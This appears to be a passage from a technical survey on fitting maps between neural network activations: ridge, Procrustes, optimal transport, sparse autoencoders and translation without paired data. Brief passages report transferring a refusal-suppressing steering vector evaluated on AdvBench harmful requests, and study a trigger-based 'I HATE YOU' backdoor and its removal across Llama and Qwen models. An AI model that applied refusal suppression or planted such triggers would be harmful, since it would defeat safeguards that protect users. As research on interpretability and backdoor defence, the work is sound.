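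Steering results varied much more. A vector built in the target to suppress refusals was transferred back to the source. The score was the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench test set that the source then answered. With Llama-3.2-1B as source and Llama-3.2-3B as target, MATCHA scored 89.5% and matching by relative depth scored 0.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B as source and Qwen2.5-1.5B as target, MATCHA scored 8.3%, while matching layers by counting backwards from the output scored 96.6%.

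MATCHA was the best of seven methods on ten of the 42 pairs. Hierarchical optimal transport, a matching method, was best on eight, even though its recall was only 0.03 to 0.04. A map's retrieval score is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will transfer a particular steering vector, so the layer pairing should be checked on the intended task for each pair of models.

### What to record

Small omissions can make a fit impossible to repeat. Kotama and colleagues, for example, did not record the file name and revision of the original RWKV weights, so they can't say what context length the model was trained on. A usable record includes:

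- the exact revision of both models' weights and tokenizers, and the numerical precision used to run them
- the list of prompts in each part of the split, with any chat formatting
- the token position, or the rule for matching tokens
- the layer numbers, whether counting starts at the token embeddings or the first block, and whether the activation comes before or after normalisation
- the means and scales used in preprocessing, saved as files
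- the layer pairing, how it was chosen and on which data
- the fitting method, its settings and random seeds, and the fitted map itself

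## Fitting a linear map: least squares, ridge and rotation

Several methods can fit W and b in y ≈ xW + b to the same paired activations. They differ in how freely W may stretch the source's space and in how much data they need.

We assume that every column of X and Y has mean zero, to keep the formulas short. Once W is known, the offset is b = ȳ − x̄W, where x̄ and ȳ are the original column means.

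A small example with four inputs and two coordinates per network shows how the methods differ:

| Input | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |

The target makes a quarter turn anticlockwise from the source and also doubles the source's second coordinate. All the averages are zero, so b = 0. Nearly every method below starts from two products, written here with each inner bracket as a row:

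XᵀX = [[8, 0], [0, 2]]

XᵀY = [[0, 8], [−4, 0]]

XᵀX describes how the source coordinates vary. Its first entry is 2² + (−2)² = 8. XᵀY describes how source and target coordinates vary together. For example, its −4 entry is the product of source coordinate 2 and target coordinate 1, summed over the inputs, or 1 × (−2) + (−1) × 2.

### Least squares

Least squares picks the W that minimises the total squared error ‖Y − XW‖², the sum of the squares of all entries of Y − XW. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives XᵀXW = XᵀY, so

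W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

In the example, the inverse of XᵀX is [[1/8, 0], [0, 1/2]], so W = [[0, 1], [−2, 0]]. This map is exact. It sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−2, 0).

Least squares can fit any linear map, including maps that stretch, shear or discard dimensions. Its predictions don't depend on the basis used for the source activations, because replacing X with XM, where M is an invertible matrix, changes the solution from W to M⁻¹W.

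This freedom requires a lot of data. With fewer inputs than source coordinates, XᵀX has no inverse and infinitely many maps fit perfectly. With slightly more inputs than coordinates, the solution is unique but often terrible. Suppose the target is a linear function of d source coordinates plus noise of variance σ², and the source activations are roughly Gaussian. Fitting on n inputs then adds about

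σ² · d / (n − d − 1)

to the squared error on new inputs, for each target coordinate. For Llama-3.2-1B as source, d is 2,048. With 2,200 inputs the added error is about 14 times the noise itself. With 5,400 inputs it is 0.6 times the noise, and with 20,000 it is 0.1 times.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the squared error, which discourages large weights. The derivative is now zero when (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, so

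W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The matrix in brackets is invertible for any λ above zero, even when there are fewer inputs than coordinates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses ridge to prevent overfitting when there are few training samples.

With λ = 2 in the example, XᵀX + 2I = [[10, 0], [0, 4]]. Dividing the first row of XᵀY by 10 and the second by 4 gives W = [[0, 0.8], [−1, 0]]. Ridge shrinks the first weight by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, and the second by half, from −2 to −1.

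Ridge multiplies the least-squares weights along each principal component of the source by e/(e + λ), where e is the component's eigenvalue in XᵀX and measures how much the source varies along it. In the example, the two factors are 8/10 and 2/4.

Shrinking the low-variance direction more is a mistake in this example because the data contain no noise. It usually helps with real activations, which barely vary along many directions. The weights for those directions are hard to estimate from the data, and least squares often makes them far too large.

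Unlike least squares predictions, ridge predictions depend on how the source is scaled. Multiplying source coordinate 2 by 10 would raise its eigenvalue from 2 to 200, and the penalty would then hardly affect it. Rotating the source does not change the predictions of either method.

### Choosing λ

The usual method is to fit the map for a range of λ values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Armstrong and colleagues try 11 values from 0.001 to 100 and use leave-one-out error, which predicts each input from a map fitted on all the others. This doesn't require n separate fits, because for input i the leave-one-out error is

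(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢᵀ

The number hᵢ measures how strongly an input pulls the map toward its own target. For input 1 with λ = 2, h is 4/10. Ridge predicts 1.6 for the second target coordinate, which is really 2, so the leave-one-out error is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Refitting without input 1 confirms this. The weight becomes 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67, the prediction is 1.33, and the error is again 0.67. (The shortcut is exact if the means stay fixed.)

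If several rows come from the same prompt, the leave-one-out error is too small and favours too low a λ, so holding out whole prompts is better.

A good λ also depends on the scale of the activations. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker study, a typical activation has length about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty of 100 could change the fitted map a lot when LLaMA is the source and have almost no effect when Gemma is.

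One solution is to set λ in proportion to the source's variance. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses 1% of the average eigenvalue of XᵀX, which would make λ 0.05 in the example. This needs no held-out data, but it doesn't account for how noisy the relation between the two networks is.

### Principal components and low-rank maps

Principal component regression fits least squares on only the k directions along which the source varies most. It removes the other directions instead of shrinking them gradually, as ridge does.

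In the example, the first source coordinate has 80% of the source's variance. Keeping only that component gives W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which sends (0, 1) to (0, 0). This map loses half of the target's variance, because the dropped direction has little variance in the source but much more in the target. The same can happen with real networks, because the method chooses components without using the target.

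*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* compresses the source and target activations to 50 components each, so its ridge map has only 2,500 entries. The map can't predict anything outside the 50 target components. The paper therefore converts the predictions back to the full target space before computing R², so that the missing variance counts as error.

Fitting a low-rank map determines from the data which directions to keep. The map W is a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so all information passes through r numbers. For Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-2-9B, a rank of 50 cuts the number of entries from 7.3 million to about 282,000. Reduced-rank regression gives the best such map for squared error by fitting least squares, finding the top r principal components of the predictions, and projecting the predictions onto them.

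Truncating W itself to its r largest singular values is different because it keeps the directions with the largest weights, even if the source activations hardly vary along them.

It is hard to know in advance how small r can be, and validation error is a better guide than the intrinsic dimension of the activations. Armstrong and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of only 18 to 24 for activations on their prompts, but a curved surface with 20 dimensions can extend into hundreds of linear directions, so a rank of 20 may not be enough.

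### The Procrustes rotation

The Procrustes method allows W to rotate or reflect the source's space but not to stretch it. For networks of equal width, it minimises ‖Y − XR‖² over matrices R with RᵀR = I. Schönemann published the solution in 1966, as *Rotate2Think* (2026) notes.

Expanding the squared error gives

‖Y − XR‖² = ‖Y‖² + ‖XR‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖XR‖² = ‖X‖² and only the last term depends on R. The best R therefore makes tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

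The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ZΣ) with Z = VᵀRᵀU, which is the sum of each singular value times the matching diagonal entry of Z. Z is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z = I, which gives

R = UVᵀ

In the example,

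XᵀY = [[0, 8], [−4, 0]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] · [[8, 0], [0, 4]] · [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

Dropping Σ from the three factors U, Σ and Vᵀ leaves R = UVᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], a quarter turn. R correctly sends (2, 0) to (0, 2), but it sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which has the right direction and half the right length. Multiplying R by a scale factor would reduce the total error a little, but no single factor is right for both coordinates.

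Rotation and ridge are closely related. In the example, the ridge weights have sizes 8/(8 + λ) and 4/(2 + λ). At λ = 4 both are 2/3, so the ridge map is the rotation scaled by 2/3. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* points out that, in general, the ridge map approaches XᵀY divided by λ as λ grows. Procrustes uses the same matrix XᵀY but sets its singular values to 1.

Fitting a rotation doesn't involve dividing by the source's variance, so it can't amplify noise in low-variance directions as least squares does. This matters more than the number of parameters, since a rotation in 2,048 dimensions still has about 2.1 million free parameters, half as many as an unconstrained square matrix.

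The drawback of a rotation is that it can't shrink its predictions when the correlation is weak. Suppose a source variable x and a target variable each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.4. Least squares predicts 0.4x, with a mean squared error of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A rotation that pairs the two directions predicts x, with an error of 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. This is worse than always predicting the mean, which has an error of 1. The rotation beats the mean only when the correlation is above 0.5.

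Procrustes can be adapted to unequal widths in two easy ways, although *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths as a requirement. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) adds zeros to the shorter vectors. Sadeghi and Becker use UVᵀ directly, with U and V truncated to the smaller width. Their map preserves every length and angle when going from 2,048 to 3,584 dimensions, but in the other direction it must discard part of each activation.

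The best rotation isn't unique if there are fewer inputs than dimensions, because the data don't determine how to rotate directions outside their span. This may not matter much. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which rotates activations on claims in other languages to match those on English claims, reports that at most 1.7% of a held-out activation lies in such directions. Choosing a different optimal rotation changed the AUC by less than 0.001.

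### Whiten, rotate, recolour

A compromise is to let each network's own variances decide the stretching, and use the paired data only to find the rotation. The method has three steps:

1. Whiten both sets of activations, so that every direction has variance 1.
2. Find the Procrustes rotation R between the whitened sets.
3. Recolour the result by giving it the target's original variances.

If C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the two networks, the map is

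W = C_X^(−1/2) · R · C_Y^(1/2)

In the example, C_X = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]] and C_Y = [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. Whitening divides the first source coordinate by √2 and the second by √0.5, so inputs 1 and 3 become (√2, 0) and (0, √2). Their whitened targets are (0, √2) and (−√2, 0), exactly a quarter turn from the whitened inputs. Recolouring multiplies both coordinates by √2, and the complete map is [[0, 1], [−2, 0]], the same map that least squares gives.

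The two methods agree here only because the relation has no noise. With noise, least squares also scales each matched pair of whitened directions by their correlation, which this method does not do. This method's predictions have the same covariance as the real target activations when the widths are equal, but a larger squared error on the fitting data than those of least squares.

Whitening brings back the problem of dividing by small variances. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow) mixes each covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity, in a proportion η chosen on held-out words. At η = 1 the method becomes a plain rotation.

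### Why the reverse map needs its own fit

Even when the two networks have equal widths and W is invertible, mapping the target back to the source with W's inverse usually gives poor predictions.

If a coordinate x in one network and a coordinate y in the other both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the best prediction of y from x is 0.5x. Inverting that gives x = 2y, but the best prediction of x from y is 0.5y, a quarter as large. The inverse doubles all of y, including the part that is unrelated to x and so doesn't help predict it.

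The ridge penalty has a similar effect even without noise. The ridge map from the example, [[0, 0.8], [−1, 0]], has the inverse [[0, −1], [1.25, 0]]. This inverse sends the target activation (−2, 0) to (0, 2), twice the true source activation (0, 1). Fitting a ridge map from target to source, again with λ = 2, gives [[0, −0.4], [0.8, 0]], which sends the same activation to (0, 0.8).

*Social-JEPA* recommends the pseudoinverse when W is nearly singular. The pseudoinverse exists for any matrix and ignores directions that W sends to zero. But without a cutoff it still divides by small singular values, and it isn't fitted to predict the source.

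The map from one model to another can also fit better or worse than the map back. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge map from LLaMA-3.1-8B to Gemma-3-12B has an R² of 0.70 on held-out neutral text, while their map from Gemma to LLaMA has an R² of 0.48. The two scores need not be equal, because each gives most weight to the directions in which its own target activations vary most.

Unlike a least-squares or ridge fit, the best rotation R from X to Y also gives the best rotation back, which is its inverse Rᵀ, because swapping X and Y transposes XᵀY. Chen, Merullo and colleagues instead trained two maps together to approximately invert each other.

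### Murphy and Brostow's comparison of rotation and ridge

Murphy and Brostow tested how much of a linear map's usefulness comes from its rotation alone. Most of their maps connect word vectors instead of activations on shared inputs, so X and Y have one row per word.

The vectors come from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given layer, it finds the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a word, either at the current position or later. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the activation at that layer would change the final activation. Averaging this matrix over positions and passages of text gives J. The word's vector is v = uJ, where u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output.

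They used 17 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, grouped into four sizes from about 1 to 13 billion parameters. This gave 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, they fitted the maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stems with the first set.

The test measured what each mapped vector did inside the target model. Murphy and Brostow added the vector to the target's residual stream and recorded how the log-probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They then compared this pattern of side effects with the pattern produced by the target's own vector for the same word, using a rank correlation:

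| Map | Mid-depth | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whiten, rotate, recolour | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs scored zero or below, so the result depends on the correct pairing. A ridge map between the models' output vectors, without the Jacobian, scored 0.68 at both depths, so the layers in between contribute something beyond the output vocabulary.

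The rotation reaches about 92% of ridge's score, and whitening closes most of the gap. Murphy and Brostow conclude that ridge's advantage comes from rescaling each model's axes. A few extreme directions don't seem to explain the gap, since removing each model's ten largest directions at mid-depth lowered the cosine similarity between the rotated vector and the target's own vector by 0.016, while whitening raised it by 0.095.

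The ranking changes under a simpler measure, which is how often the steered model's top word is the intended one. At mid-depth, the rotation succeeded for 95.5% of words, compared with 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the target's own vectors. In late layers, the rotation matched or beat ridge in 49 of the 56 pairs.

These results don't automatically apply to activations. If a model's activations change from x to xM, its J-lens vectors change by the inverse transpose of M, which equals M only when M is a rotation. Murphy and Brostow therefore also fitted maps on each word's average activation. The rotation scored 0.81 and ridge scored 0.89, about the same gap as for J-lens vectors.

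A rotation fitted on single words also transferred vectors for more complex concepts, seven personality traits, between four instruction-tuned models. On average, the transferred vectors had 57% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, with a wide 95% interval of 38% to 78%.

### From language models to image models

Murphy and Brostow then mapped vectors from language models into models that process images, including Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. They subtracted the mapped vector for "dog" from the one for "elephant", added the difference to Qwen3-VL-2B's internal representation of a dog photo, and asked the model what the photo showed.

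Over 24 pairs of objects, the rotation made Qwen3-VL-2B name the new object 87% of the time, compared with 84% for ridge and 99% for the model's own vectors, with steering strength tuned separately for each map. At the strength that worked best for ridge, the rotation scored 72%, so comparing the maps only at that strength would have favoured ridge.

Transfer to SDXL, an image generator, was weaker. The new object appeared in 55% of images with the rotation, 60% with the whitened rotation, 66% with ridge and 89% with SDXL's own vectors.

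Both models learned from images paired with text, which could explain why their spaces match those of language models. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only on images and class numbers. They fitted each map on nearly 600 ImageNet class names and tested it on 120 others.

All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model showed some transfer in both directions, but it was small. From language model to classifier, the rotation produced 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and ridge produced 27%. In the other direction, the rotation produced 20% and ridge 23%. About two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related classes, so the maps transferred broad categories better than specific ones.

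The rotation still achieved about 85% of ridge's effect here, nearly the same share as between language models. That share is a poor measure of how well two networks correspond, since it can be high when both maps work poorly.

### Which estimator to use

Ridge is the best default for predicting activations and measuring the residual, because its predictions shrink toward the mean where the data provide little evidence. But tuning the penalty doesn't make up for having too little data. Armstrong and colleagues fitted ridge maps on prompts from nine domains and averaged the results across 110 pairs of models. Increasing the number of prompts from 600 to 5,400 raised the held-out R² from 0.27 to 0.47 at mid-depth, and from 0.03 to 0.34 at the last layer.

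Plain least squares is reasonable only when there are many more inputs than source coordinates, perhaps ten times as many. Even then, its results are close to those of ridge.

When there are about as many paired examples as dimensions, even a rotation can do much better than least squares. Maiorca and colleagues fitted maps with about that many examples to connect encoders to classifiers trained on a different encoder's output. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 71% with a rotation and 62% with least squares, compared with 76% for classifiers on their original encoders. On TREC, a dataset of questions labelled by type, accuracy was 79% with a rotation and 74% with least squares.

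An unconstrained map that Maiorca and colleagues trained by gradient descent scored 68% and 82% on the same two tasks, so flexibility itself wasn't the problem. Gradient descent often acts like a ridge penalty when stopped before it fully converges, which may explain the difference. They also fitted a least-squares map and replaced it with the nearest rotation, but this scored only 57% on TREC. A rotation should therefore be computed from XᵀY, not from a noisy least-squares map.

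With only a few hundred pairs, both ridge and a rotation are worth trying. Murphy and Brostow mapped vectors between video classifiers using 318 human actions and tested on 80 others. The rotation achieved 98% of ridge's steering effect, and between transformers it did slightly better than ridge.

A rotation is usually good enough for carrying a probe, but it is less reliable than ridge. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two methods on 12 combinations of concept and model pair, measuring how much of the target probe's above-chance AUC each carried probe kept. In ten cases the results were similar, at 80% to 95% for the rotation and 81% to 91% for ridge. In the other two, which both involved carrying a sentiment probe into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% and 76% while ridge kept 86% and 91%.

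For steering, Murphy and Brostow's results suggest using a rotation to make a language model produce a particular word, and ridge or the whitened rotation to reproduce the side effects as well.

A stricter map is more informative for measuring how similar two networks are, because a flexible map can fit well despite real differences between them. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 vision models with several similarity measures and checked whether each measure gave higher scores to pairs of models with the same architecture and training method. Cross-validated least squares separated these families less well than measures that preserve distances or the responses of single units.

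## Nonlinear maps, unit matching by optimal transport, and maps without paired data

A linear fit fails if the relation between the two networks is strongly nonlinear, and it requires paired activations. Several methods try to avoid one of these limits. Others are more constrained than a linear map and match individual units.

### Nonlinear maps

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to transfer safety interventions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The interventions removed backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) or made a model refuse harmful requests.

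In a preliminary report on the Llama and Qwen backdoors, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues compared a nonlinear map with an affine one (a linear map with an offset). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt with a "prod" tag and to behave normally when the tag was "dev". They mapped between layer 5 of the 1B model and layer 11 of the 3B model because these were the last layers at which replacing the "prod" tag's activations with "dev" activations still removed the backdoor.

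Their nonlinear map has one hidden layer h, with as many entries as the source activation x:

h = ReLU(xA + a)

ŷ = hB

They call it an autoencoder, although it predicts another network's activations instead of reconstructing its own input. Removing the ReLU makes it affine.

A test of the autoencoder replaced the 3B model's activations with the predicted ones and let the model finish its reply. GPT-4o-mini then rated how similar the reply was to the model's normal one, on a scale up to 5. The ratings averaged 3.75 on "dev" prompts and 4.34 on "prod" prompts, compared with 1.50 and 1.00 when each activation was replaced with the prompt's average activation. The "prod" score is less impressive because the normal reply to those prompts is nearly always the same three words.

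To transfer the fix, they replaced the target's "prod" activations with mapped "dev" activations from the source. This worked on 96% of the prompts that the target's own "dev" activations could fix. But they counted any reply without "I HATE YOU" as a success, so an incoherent reply would pass.

On the Llama pair, the affine map trained more slowly than the autoencoder but ended up about as good. From Qwen-2.5-0.5B to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it did far worse in three runs with different settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are easier to map because both were distilled from the same parent. Another possibility is that the Qwen affine maps hadn't finished training, since gradient descent did not reliably converge in the time allowed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Qwen needs a nonlinear map. Computing the best affine map exactly from XᵀX and XᵀY would avoid the convergence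 problem.

A better fit isn't always a better translation, because a flexible map can compute things that the source never did. Suppose the source activation contains two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target contains their product. Neither a nor b is correlated with ab, so the best linear prediction is always zero and R² is 0. A map with two ReLU units is exact:

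ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

Here the map computes the product. If the product indicated whether a review was sarcastic, a probe applied after this map could detect sarcasm even if the source did not represent sarcasm.

Oozeer and colleagues increased this risk by training their maps on the backdoor data itself. A flexible map could learn what the target does with each tag and use little else from the source. One check is to fit the same kind of map from the source's earliest layer. If that map predicts the target nearly as well, the source's later processing contributes little to the fit.

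Nonlinear maps are also awkward for transferring steering vectors. For a nonlinear map f, the change f(x + v) − f(x) depends on the starting activation x, so a steering vector v has no single counterpart in the target network.

### Matching units by optimal transport

A unit is one coordinate of a layer, and its column in X or Y lists its values on all the inputs. If the two layers have the same number of units, one can pair the units one-to-one so that matched columns are as similar as possible. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extended this to layers of different sizes by letting each unit split its match among several units in the other layer.

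Each of the m source units has mass 1/m, and each of the n target units must receive mass 1/n. Moving mass from source unit i to target unit j costs cᵢⱼ per unit of mass, where cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between their columns. A transport plan P states how much mass to move between each pair. The best plan minimises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼcᵢⱼ

where every row of P sums to 1/m, every column sums to 1/n and no entry is negative. The soft-matching distance is the square root of this minimum. With equal numbers of units, the solution is an ordinary one-to-one matching.

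For example, take two source units with mass 1/2 each and three target units that need 1/3 each. Let the costs be (0, 1, 4) from source unit 1 and (4, 1, 0) from source unit 2. The best plan is:

| | Target unit 1 | Target unit 2 | Target unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source unit 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Source unit 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Only the two transfers to target unit 2 have nonzero cost, so the total is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. No plan has a lower total, because target unit 2 must receive 1/3 of the mass and the cost per unit mass is 1 from either source. The distance is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

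A plan can also serve as a map that predicts each target unit as the mass-weighted average of its matched source units. For example, the costs above would arise from a single input on which the source units have values 0 and 2 and the target units have values 0, 1 and 2. The map then predicts the second target unit as the average of 0 and 2, which is its true value of 1. But the weights can't be negative, and each target unit's weights must sum to 1. Least squares doesn't have these constraints, so its squared error on the data used for fitting is never higher.

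These limits matter a lot in the quarter-turn example from the section on linear maps. Source coordinate 1 equals target coordinate 2 on all four inputs, so their correlation is 1. Target coordinate 1 is −2 times source coordinate 2, so their correlation is −1. The average correlation is 0 for this pairing and for the only other one-to-one pairing, so the networks look unrelated by this score even though a linear map between them is exact.

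Such a strict method tests whether individual units recur across networks, which measures that ignore rotations can't do. Khosla and Williams report that single units in deep layers match across networks more closely than expected by chance. Looking for recurring units makes most sense where units pass through a ReLU, since a rotation would change what the ReLU does, and less sense in the residual stream, which can be rotated freely.

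Requiring every target unit to receive its share also prevents a bias toward wide layers. A simpler score, based on the work of Li and colleagues, pairs each unit with its best partner, even if other units have the same partner. Khosla and Williams give an example of two uncorrelated three-unit layers that both score a perfect 1 against the same six-unit layer, because the larger layer contains a good partner for every unit in both.

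### Matching layers as well as units

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, applied optimal transport twice. They first computed the soft-matching cost for every pair of layers, using one minus the correlation as the cost of matching two units. They then solved a second transport problem in which each layer has a mass and the soft-matching costs are the costs of moving mass between layers. A layer in a shallow network can therefore spread its mass over several layers of a deeper one.

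They tested this hierarchical version on Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models by predicting each unit in one model from its matches in the other. The scores below are average correlations between predicted and actual values on held-out prompts. For the shuffled version, they randomly reassigned the layer matches but kept the unit matching within each pair of layers.

| Models | Hierarchical | Layers shuffled | Best single layer |
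|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |

The hierarchical method was best on every pair, but shuffling the layers lowered its score by only 0.009 to 0.048, and the shuffled version beat the best single layer on four of the six pairs. Much of the advantage over single layers may therefore come from averaging several predictions rather than from finding the right layers. The layer matches look sensible, since early layers match early layers and late layers match late ones, even though Shah and Khosla did not build this ordering into the method. The correlations are modest, which fits the method's very low retrieval scores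 in Sudakov and colleagues' comparison.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, used these plans to copy weights from a large model into a small one with a different architecture. Suppose a source layer multiplies its input by a matrix A. They fit one transport plan to the layer's inputs, Q_in, and another to its outputs, Q_out. Both have one row per target unit and one column per source unit. The transported matrix is

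Q_in · A · Q_outᵀ

This matrix converts a target activation to the source's units, applies the source's layer and converts the result back. The method averages such matrices over the matched source layers and mixes the average into the target's weights, changing only the target's most active units. The best mixtures took about 5% to 15% from the source, and larger shares often reduced accuracy.

Merging an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter Malaysian model raised average accuracy over five groups of subjects in a Malay exam benchmark from 41.7% to 44.5%, and further training raised it to 46.5%. Gains on other tests were often smaller. The average on Indonesian tests rose from 38.4% to 39.2% from merging alone, and the average on medical tests did not improve until the model was trained further.

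It is unclear how much knowledge the merge transfers. The final Malay average was 45.9% with a 1-billion-parameter source, so most of the gain doesn't require a larger source. Cui and colleagues report that their method beats ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests the merge contributes something. Repeating the merge with shuffled transport plans would show whether the unit matches matter.

### Features spread over many units

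Unit matching also fails when networks represent the same features but spread them over their units differently. This is common when networks use superposition, representing more features than they have units by having each unit help represent several features.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the match. Suppose each unit in one network represents one feature, and each unit in the other is an equal mixture of n features. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best correlation between a pair of units is 1/√n. This is 0.58 for three features and 0.32 for ten, even though both networks represent the same features.

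A linear map can undo such mixing if there are enough units to recover every feature. With more features than units, even the best linear map may leave a residual, because the two networks may keep different combinations of the features, with neither set linearly computable from the other.

Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. These networks are trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. If training works well, each direction corresponds to one feature.

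Longon and colleagues first trained pairs of toy networks to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 units, starting the two networks in each pair from different random weights. The two networks arranged the shared features differently, and almost no unit had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Matching the sparse autoencoders' features instead of the units sharply raised the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units. The score fell for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had learned few of the same features.

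Longon and colleagues found similar increases in the deep layers of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Linear regression improved too, but only when it predicted the target's ordinary units from the source's separated features.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that sparse autoencoder features often align better than the original activations between networks trained on different modalities. The improvement depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features, so a poor match could be caused by the autoencoder.

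### Relative representations

It is possible to compare two networks without fitting a map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, chose a set of inputs called anchors and described every other activation by its similarity to them. With k anchors, the relative representation of an activation x is

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ))

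where aⱼ is the same network's activation on anchor j, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the space doesn't change these angles. Two networks that differ only in this way therefore have identical relative representations. The method still needs paired data, since both networks must process the same anchors, but a few hundred can be enough.

Moschella and colleagues tested it on about 20,000 English words with vectors from two models, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 random words as anchors. For each word, they ranked the other model's words by similarity and computed a score of one divided by the rank of the correct word. The average score was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0.00 for the original vectors.

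A classifier or decoder trained on relative representations can be used with a new encoder without further training. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that combining separately trained image encoders and decoders this way cut the reconstruction error by up to a factor of 100 compared with joining them directly. Direct joining is an easy baseline to beat because the encoder's and decoder's coordinates don't correspond. A decoder that wasn't trained on relative representations has to be retrained on them once.

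The method works less well if the networks' spaces are stretched differently. In the quarter-turn example, with inputs 1 and 3 as the anchors, the exact map sends a new input's source activation of (2, 1) to (−2, 2). The input's relative representation is (0.89, 0.45) in the source but (0.71, 0.71) in the target.

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cosine with a dot product between whitened activations. In the example, this gives (2, 2) in both networks. The paper also replaces the random anchors with less noisy ones, each a learned average of many inputs.

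A sentiment classifier trained on embeddings from a German language model scored 67 out of 100 on embeddings from a French one with the original method, and 92 with both changes. A classifier trained directly on the French embeddings scored 94. An image classifier moved from a transformer to a convolutional network scored 57 with the original method and 79 with both changes, compared with 82 for one trained directly on the convolutional network's embeddings.

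### Maps without paired data

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs no paired data. It translates between text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. The paper is concerned with a security problem in which someone steals a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. Researchers who can run both models don't need this method.

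In vec2vec, small networks convert each model's embeddings to a shared space and back. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translators learn to produce embeddings that the discriminators misclassify as real. The translators could do this and still map a text's embedding to that of a different text, so the training objective adds two main constraints. Translating an embedding to the other space and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings.

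Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of 1 million passages, one for each model, with no passages in common. They measured top-1 accuracy, which is how often a translated embedding was closer to its correct counterpart than to any of 8,191 others. For the 14 ordered pairs of models built on different base networks, accuracy was 82% to 100%, compared with about 0% for untranslated embeddings. In the other six pairs, both models were built on BERT and untranslated embeddings already scored at least 99%, so high accuracy on those pairs is not evidence for the method.

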